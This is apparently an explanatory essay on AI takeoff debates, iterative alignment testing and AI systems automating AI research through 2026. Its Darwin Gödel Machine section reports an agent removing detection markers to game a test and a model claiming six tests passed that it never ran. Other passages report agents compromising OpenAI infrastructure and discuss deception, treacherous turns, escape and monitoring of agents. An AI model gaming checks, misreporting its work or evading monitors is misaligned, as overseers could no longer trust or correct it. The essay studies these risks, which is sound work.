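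Some of this automation had already begun by 2017, when researchers reported programs that found better designs for neural networks and better ways to train them. People still had to define the range of possibilities that the programs searched, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time. But even narrow automation could help researchers test their ideas much faster. This process resembles the one Anthropic described in 2026 far more closely than the seed AI does.

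Drexler was hopeful because he thought developers could separate building an AI system from using it. A translation system may need vast knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need to build other AI systems or change itself while it translates. Its developers can test a fixed version at length before releasing it. Drexler argued that research into better algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance because people would still supervise the applications that used them.

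If this separation holds, rapid AI development need not stop people from testing and correcting the products they use. They could catch inherited faults in each product before release, and a product with a narrow task would be less able to cause irreversible harm. Drexler still saw danger, because AI services could help people build dangerous agents and extreme risks might arrive sooner than expected.

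The separation is also hard to maintain when the product can do research. Anthropic sells Claude to customers and uses it to help build the next version. Anthropic can still test each version before release, but that version is much less confined than a translator and may already be helping with the tests.

### What deep learning changed

In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon find insights that changed people's views about intelligent systems. Deep learning did change those views over the following decade.

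In deep learning, a programmer writes a training procedure, and a computer uses it to adjust the numbers inside a large neural network, a little at a time, so that the network's outputs improve. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), GPT-3, an early large language model, had more than 173 billion of these numbers. Nobody chose them individually or could work out from them exactly how the model would reason.

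This made it much harder to imagine proving that a program will pursue the right goal. Such a proof requires a useful description of how the program works, and a list of billions of numbers doesn't provide one.

The shift to trained models also made the seed AI less plausible. A trained model can't improve its main abilities just by rewriting its source code. To build a much better successor, it has to do roughly the same work as human developers, including gathering data, designing a training run and obtaining enough computing power. In the mid-2010s the computing power used to train the largest models grew about tenfold each year. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more data.

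Because training runs were expensive, a dozen generations seemed more realistic than a million unattended rewrites. Developers could test each generation before training the next, so they no longer needed the one-in-a-hundred-million failure rate that made proof attractive for a seed AI. Expensive training runs slowed improvement but didn't set a firm minimum time between versions, because developers could still make some changes quickly, such as giving an existing model better tools or a little more training.

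Safety researchers could also study existing models, some of which produced toxic or biased text, flattered users, or stated a desire for power. Developers could look for these faults and try to train them away. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Another, Constitutional AI, has a model judge answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human feedback.

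These methods made models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt them. MIRI's formal work had produced results about idealised agents that nobody was building. This difference probably did more to persuade people to favour iteration than any argument about takeoff.

### How companies made iteration their policy

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses. OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company expected at the time that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which would mean developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they seemed. The company later came to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which people learn from the current system how to make the next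 one safe.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, set out a plan to release successively more powerful systems and learn from how people used them. One aim was to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Gradual releases would also give governments and the public time to adapt.

If people found a way to get harmful advice from a weak model, its developer could change the training before building a stronger one. But this works only if the first mistake is small enough to recover from. OpenAI acknowledged that it might have to change its plans significantly if releases became too dangerous, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race.

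Anthropic gave a more scientific reason for iteration. Researchers usually need to test their ideas against the thing they are studying, and without such tests they might spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic also argued that small models weren't enough, because some faults might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities and some safety methods work only on large models. It therefore wanted to study the most capable systems, but admitted that building them for safety research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology.

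However, Anthropic did not assume that testing would succeed. It described optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, in which safety takes a major scientific effort; and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so people must not build it. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

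This limits how much a successful test can show. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic scenario a 20% chance, and today's models have a 95% chance of passing a test whether or not that scenario is true. If the models pass, the chance of the pessimistic scenario is still 20%. The test might reveal ordinary faults, but to learn whether the pessimistic scenario is true, researchers need a test that models would be less likely to pass if it were.

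### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky challenges the idea that developers can safely learn as they go. He thinks people could solve alignment within a hundred years if they could keep trying after every failure, but that the first critical try can't be repeated if it fails.

He gives several examples of what could make a system this dangerous. It might be able to design a weapon or manipulate people into doing what it wants. It might also gain unauthorized access to the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. In that last case, the model could escape while the company was still testing it, so developers could face a critical try before they had released it and seen how customers used it.

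Yudkowsky thinks a model's abilities are likely to carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. If a model has a false belief about the world, it will make bad predictions, and training can correct the belief. But a wrong goal can go unnoticed throughout training, as with the system rewarded for making people smile, leaving no mistake to correct.

Repeated correction could make a fault harder to find. Suppose developers train a model until a detector for dangerous thoughts no longer finds any. The model may have fewer dangerous thoughts, or it may have learned to think them in a way the detector misses. Yudkowsky expects some of both.

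In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people will probably avoid disaster if they can see the important faults and fix them. He concluded that researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where this process fails. It could fail because AI improves too quickly, because a system deceives its developers, or because people don't know what to look for.

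In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap, simple fusion power generator. The design works, but nobody asks whether it would also make it easy to build a bomb. More tests of the generator's power output would not reveal the danger. Training a system to produce results that people approve of could make this worse, because the system would learn to make its work look good to people who had missed the problem. The example is a sensible reason to study failures of iteration, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

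In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated the first-try argument for general readers. They compared AI alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers can make mistakes they can't easily correct. In a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in AI abilities but does too little to show that one will happen. If AI improves gradually, people have more chances to learn from systems that are almost as capable as the dangerous ones.

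Collier is right that gradual improvement makes earlier tests more informative. But a system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities did not. Suppose an AI system would try to take over only if it had at least a 90% chance of success, and that this chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each new version. Developers would see 89 well-behaved versions, and then one that tried to take over. No version would be much more capable than the one before it. To avoid this, developers would need a way to find out what a system would do if it had a better chance of success.

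### Christiano's answer

Christiano responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He said researchers could already study simple models of alignment failures and try to understand what happens inside neural networks.

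He also disputed how far good behaviour would have to transfer. He saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require a single leap from safe training to use at a much higher level of intelligence. Developers could keep training a system as it gradually became more intelligent, correcting new faults as they appeared. Each correction would then need to work only on a slightly more capable system.

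Yudkowsky worried that a system might hide its abilities until it could take over. Christiano replied that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, so training would tend to remove systems that held back. He argued that developers would see systems do something slightly less impressive before they had one that could build advanced nanotechnology.

This is a better answer to hidden abilities than to hidden goals, because a system preparing a treacherous turn could still do its best work during training. In the same essay, Christiano agreed that, at some level of capability, systems with many different motivations would do well in training because doing so would help them keep their influence.

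Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception in advance, for example by creating a model that hides its goals and seeing which methods reveal them. *AGI Ruin* argues that many other problems may appear only after deception does. Christiano replied that people will die anyway if they fail to solve deception, but can go on to study the remaining problems if they solve it. Deception is therefore an especially important test case, because solving it would restore people's ability to learn from later tests.

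Christiano also rejected the idea of a threshold at which AI suddenly becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expected AI systems to do research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research in general, they could probably speed up alignment research a great deal too. He did not claim that this would guarantee success.

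Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky but accepted much of the early argument. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. He also thought AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or possibly months. Companies could probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures might not force them to solve it in time. He therefore thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions. If the problem was severe and arrived quickly, it would help to have a plan that looked workable on paper, though people would still have to adapt it.

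An earlier exchange shows why more experiments might not settle the disagreement. Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky treat the difficulty of various alignment problems as an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". For example, simple learning systems might have faults that Christiano expected more capable systems to overcome. Even if Christiano was right, Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would survive long enough for that to happen.

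### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI abandoned its 2014 programme, but not because its leaders had decided that ordinary testing would be enough. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described a plan to bring together people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there." The plan depended on them making enough progress before others built powerful AI.

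In a strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it began in 2017 had made too little progress. Yudkowsky later reported in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had tried and failed to solve the shutdown button problem. By January 2024, MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This led to its present call for a halt.

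Yudkowsky treated MIRI's failure to design a system that accepts correction as one sign of how hard alignment is. Christiano thought it was weak evidence, because society had put very little effort into alignment and MIRI would probably struggle with most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. By the time companies had settled on testing, the main group looking for a theoretical alternative had not found one that companies could use, though this doesn't show that nobody can design such a system.

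### What remained in dispute by 2023

By 2023 the early argument had become less convincing, mainly in its claims about speed. Deep learning had made rapid self-rewriting by a single program look much less likely, and companies expected to learn from a series of gradually improving models. They had not shown that those lessons would always apply to later models, and OpenAI later called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Companies also had not found a way to recover if a sufficiently powerful system took control. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that such a takeover could be irreversible, but disagreed about how much people could learn beforehand.

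In its 2023 plan, OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages to be fast even if the transition started slowly. Anthropic also warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make the transition especially fast. It thought this had already begun in a small way, with models that helped its researchers write code.

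## AI systems take over parts of AI research, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into Anthropic's shared codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic reported, Claude wrote more than 80% of it. OpenAI and Google also use AI to some degree for nearly all of their technical work, according to Chan and colleagues.

A computer can score much of this work, for example by measuring how fast a program runs. AI systems have become very good at such work, but they are much weaker at deciding which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough. Two research systems from 2025 show how much AI can achieve when it has a score to improve.

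### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped that condition in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), arguing that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool could confuse the language model that has to use it, even if the tool seems certain to improve the coding agent. Their system therefore makes the change and then measures the result.

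A coding agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives it tools and a routine to follow. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. Their system then repeated the following cycle 80 times.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
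3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive, provided that it can still edit code.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, the best agent solved 50% of the sampled tasks, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. For example, the agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

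Some of the gain came from agents getting better at improving agents. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used in its search. Without any retraining, that model solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Anyone who had tested it only with the simple tools would have badly underestimated what it could do.

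The Darwin Gödel Machine is still a long way from a seed AI. It can't change the language model inside the agent, the tests, or the procedure that chooses parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with fewer limits, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The version that finishes the task may therefore be one that nobody has tested.

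Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to repair a fault, and one agent gamed the test. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert markers whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. They hid the detection code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

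One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying fault remained. Another agent got the second-highest score by actually reducing the problem, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output. Someone who looked only at the scores would have picked the wrong agent. The researchers could see what the first agent had done because its change was only a few lines of readable code.

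Bringing back the proof requirement would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine built to maximize the detector's score could have proved that removing the markers would raise the score.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary system that the company used on its own computing systems. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

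AlphaEvolve improves other programs, including some that help to train the Gemini models it runs on. It made one important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time. That is the most that any speedup of the routine could have saved.

A 1% saving shortens a three-month training run by a little less than a day. AlphaEvolve would have to find 69 such savings in a row to halve the training time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is valuable to a company of Google's size but not an explosive gain. The saving in people's time may matter more for the pace of research. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a routine of this kind used to take experts weeks and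 now takes days of automated experiments.

AlphaEvolve suits problems where a computer can check the answer. When it proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's chips, engineers could verify the new design because they knew exactly what the circuit had to compute. Nobody has a similar specification for a well-behaved language model. Even in mathematics, writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

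### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into its codebase that it can attribute to Claude. Merging means adding a change to the version everyone shares. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

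In March 2026 the company also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also takes a more controlled measurement each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

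The models' results can be usefully compared because the task stayed the same. But the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so a developer can't expect to train a real model 52 times faster. The human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show what a specialist could do in a month.

To measure judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, such as following the wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

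Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher easy to beat. The percentages therefore don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in ten, and a model beat them 64% of the time at those and 20% at the rest, the model would have the better suggestion at about 24% of all decisions. It could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to listen to it. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because it compares models on the same moments.

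Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September 2026. The measure rates research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

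Claude "leads" work at AL4 only after a person gives it the task, so it isn't directing a quarter of Anthropic's research as a senior scientist would. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, from Slack messages and other internal records. These ratings may be wrong about how much a person contributed, particularly if the person did much of their thinking without writing it down. The increase since February is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the 26% of the work that Claude leads may not account for 26% of the progress.

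### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By September 2026, the company had reached its goal of building one, according to its own measurements.

By the middle of August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so time spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as time spent finding something useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless called this more than three days of research output.

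OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed, grouping tasks by how long they would take a person and using an AI classifier to judge the results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which may leave out some of the most open-ended work.

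The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, apparently because agents could now answer many of their questions. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Agents also still fail at some ordinary research work. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

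### Research without a score

Much research, unlike the speed-up task and AlphaEvolve, has no number for an AI system to improve. Some developers have instead tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system named AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted.

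Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, without the papers' methods or results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

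The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. The researchers had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small and unconvincing experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

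The agents received good criticism but made poor use of it. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, but they needed to design better experiments. AI may therefore be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, because the reviewers would supply the missing score. The experiment can't settle this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

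Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes mid-2026 and may not last.

How much these failures matter depends on how companies make progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents that can't write a good paper could still do much of that work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research. The two accounts are compatible if agents speed up the routine work while people still choose the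 direction.

### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast progress

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its system card, a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI. A model can make code run 52 times faster without causing such an acceleration.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how both can be true. Suppose that AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

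1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. To more than double the project's speed, AI has to speed up tasks that used to take more than half of the total time. Anthropic's bottleneck in code review is a small example of slow work holding back the rest.

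People shift towards work that has become quicker to do, but the formula assumes that they keep doing the same mixture of work. Anthropic's engineers now build tools and fix old problems that nobody would previously have had time for. In one month Claude made more than 800 fixes that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. Some of this extra work was a low priority before Claude made it quicker, so four years of fixes may add much less than four years of progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

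### From one model to the next

The effect on testing depends on where AI systems do the work and where people can still stop them. Companies differ in the details, but a new model generally goes through five stages.

**Data and code.** People decide what kind of model to build and how much computing power to use. AI systems write most of the code and some of the data, since models now learn partly from their own attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Before Anthropic merges a change, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws. In a test on past changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that had led to incidents on claude.ai. People can also reject a change, but once Claude writes code faster than they can read it, they must either delay the work or read less of the code.

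**The training run.** A main training run can take three months or more, and agents increasingly monitor and repair these runs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. People decide whether to start a main run and can stop it if something looks wrong. They can't check a partly trained model by reading it, as they might read a program, so they have to test how it behaves.

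In post-training, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. They use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page system card leaves this out. An older model that helps choose tasks or rewards also helps shape how the newer one behaves, so faults could pass between models quite easily.

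People can interrupt this stage as well. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The agents had already done some damage before people intervened, which suggests that a model that can use tools may be able to cause harm before it reaches its final tests.

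**Evaluation.** Developers test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and people decide whether to release it. They can also restrict a model before the results are final. On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, and the extra computing power used on those offset about 85% of the fall. A worrying test result can therefore slow work on one model without slowing the whole laboratory much.

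**Internal use.** A company usually starts using a model before the public can, and the model then begins to help develop its successor. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's billion or so decisions. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and passes around 50 to people.

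People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. This could be enough if the automated systems reliably pick out the worst cases. To check this, people would also have to read a sample of the transcripts that the systems classify as harmless.

### How this differs from a seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI would write its next version, approve it and become it. At a laboratory, Claude might write a faster training routine in an afternoon, but no model benefits until the laboratory trains one with it. The old model does not change, and people can test the new one before they rely on it.

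People also choose what to train the new model to do. A seed AI with a faulty goal would tend to reject correction. If Claude had a faulty goal, Anthropic's staff could still try to train it out of the next model, even if the current model preferred to keep it. But the staff would have to notice the fault, and the current model would have to write the training code and tests honestly.

In some ways, though, laboratories are moving closer to the seed AI. Better tools can make a model much more capable without a new training run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A laboratory whose agents improve their own tools every day might do only two training runs a year and still have hundreds of slightly different systems to test.

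AI systems are also taking over the job of checking the work. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews proposed changes, judges whether coding sessions succeeded, and rates how much of the research it leads. People can still overrule Claude, but they often learn about a problem only if an AI system reports it. The laboratory would still have separate stages for doing and checking the work, which a seed AI lacks, but the checks would not be fully independent because Claude does both.

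### Ten tested generations

Suppose that a laboratory builds ten models in succession, each with a 1% chance of a fault that gets past the tests and does damage nobody can undo. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. A seed AI with the same failure rate would almost certainly fail within its first thousand rewrites. A 10% chance of an irreversible disaster is still far too high for most people to accept. But better tests could bring it down, and the laboratory has time to run them. Ten training runs of three months each would take two and a half years if they came one after another.

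A developer would need about 300 generations without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than 1%, by the same rule that applies to testing a seed AI. Nobody could confirm the 1% figure by counting failures, so any such estimate must rest on evidence about the faults and the tests.

That evidence is easy to misread if the tests share a weakness. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault and that three checks each miss a tenth of such faults. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the fault in only one model in 10,000. If all three rely on the same AI system and miss exactly the same faults, the second and third checks add nothing, and one model in 100 gets through with a serious fault.

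Successive generations aren't independent either. They share code, training data and tests, and each model helps to build the next. This dependence alone doesn't make the 90% figure too high. If every generation has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is at most 10%, however closely their failures are linked. But the failure rate may not stay at 1%.

Inherited faults could raise the failure rate, especially if a faulty model weakens the tests for its successor. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each generation, to 10% in the tenth. The chance that all ten succeed falls to about 57%. If each generation instead helps people find faults, and the rate halves every time, the chance rises to about 98%. The outcome depends heavily on whether people find and repair a model's faults before it works on its successor.

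## How fast the process could run, estimates from 2023 to 2026

Automated AI research could greatly shorten the two and a half years that a laboratory would otherwise have for testing ten successive models. Most estimates of the reduction rely on one simple growth model and a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The growth model

In a 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a summary and critique of his work. In his model, the feedback loop between better software and faster research could speed up or die away.

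Daniel Eth and Davidson focused on this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They argued that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even without more hardware.

Researchers usually describe the loop with an equation that economists first applied to whole economies:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

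Here *A* is the quality of the software, which usually means how much a laboratory can do with a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, or run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips. *L* is the amount of research labour done by people or AI systems, and *c* is a constant.

The exponent *a* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the rate at which the same researchers improve the software halves each time *A* doubles.

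A laboratory can't double its staff whenever its software improves. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of *A* lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

where *k* is another constant. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. Researchers express this as the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes 4.5 months.

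- If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce can make up for it, and progress slows. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the first four doublings take 4.5, 6.4, 9 and 12.7 months.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 4.5 months.
- If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates. With *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1, the first four doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

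Progress could still be rapid for a time even if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run between 2 million and 200 million expert-level AI researchers, if each needed about as much computing power as today's systems. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. Progress could speed up suddenly when the AI researchers start work, then gradually slow.

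### Estimates of *r*

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three areas of AI. It uses the number of published papers as a rough measure of research labour and compares this with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use computing power. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above 1. The other two ranges start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

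Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software would improve if such values lasted and nothing else slowed progress. They averaged the three areas to get *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, which means each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now.

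The same *r* can also produce a slower acceleration. With an *a* of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but growth models of this kind usually assume that doubling researchers at most doubles the pace. If *a* is 1 and *b* falls enough to keep *r* the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

The result also depends on the starting rate, a doubling every 4.5 months, which is about a sixfold improvement each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cites estimates of threefold to sixfold. At threefold, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 29 months, or 39 months if *a* is also 1. However, Chan and colleagues begin their calculation at today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

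These figures also cover only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If so, and if computing power keeps growing as before, software progress at ten times today's pace would make overall AI progress about 5.5 times as fast.

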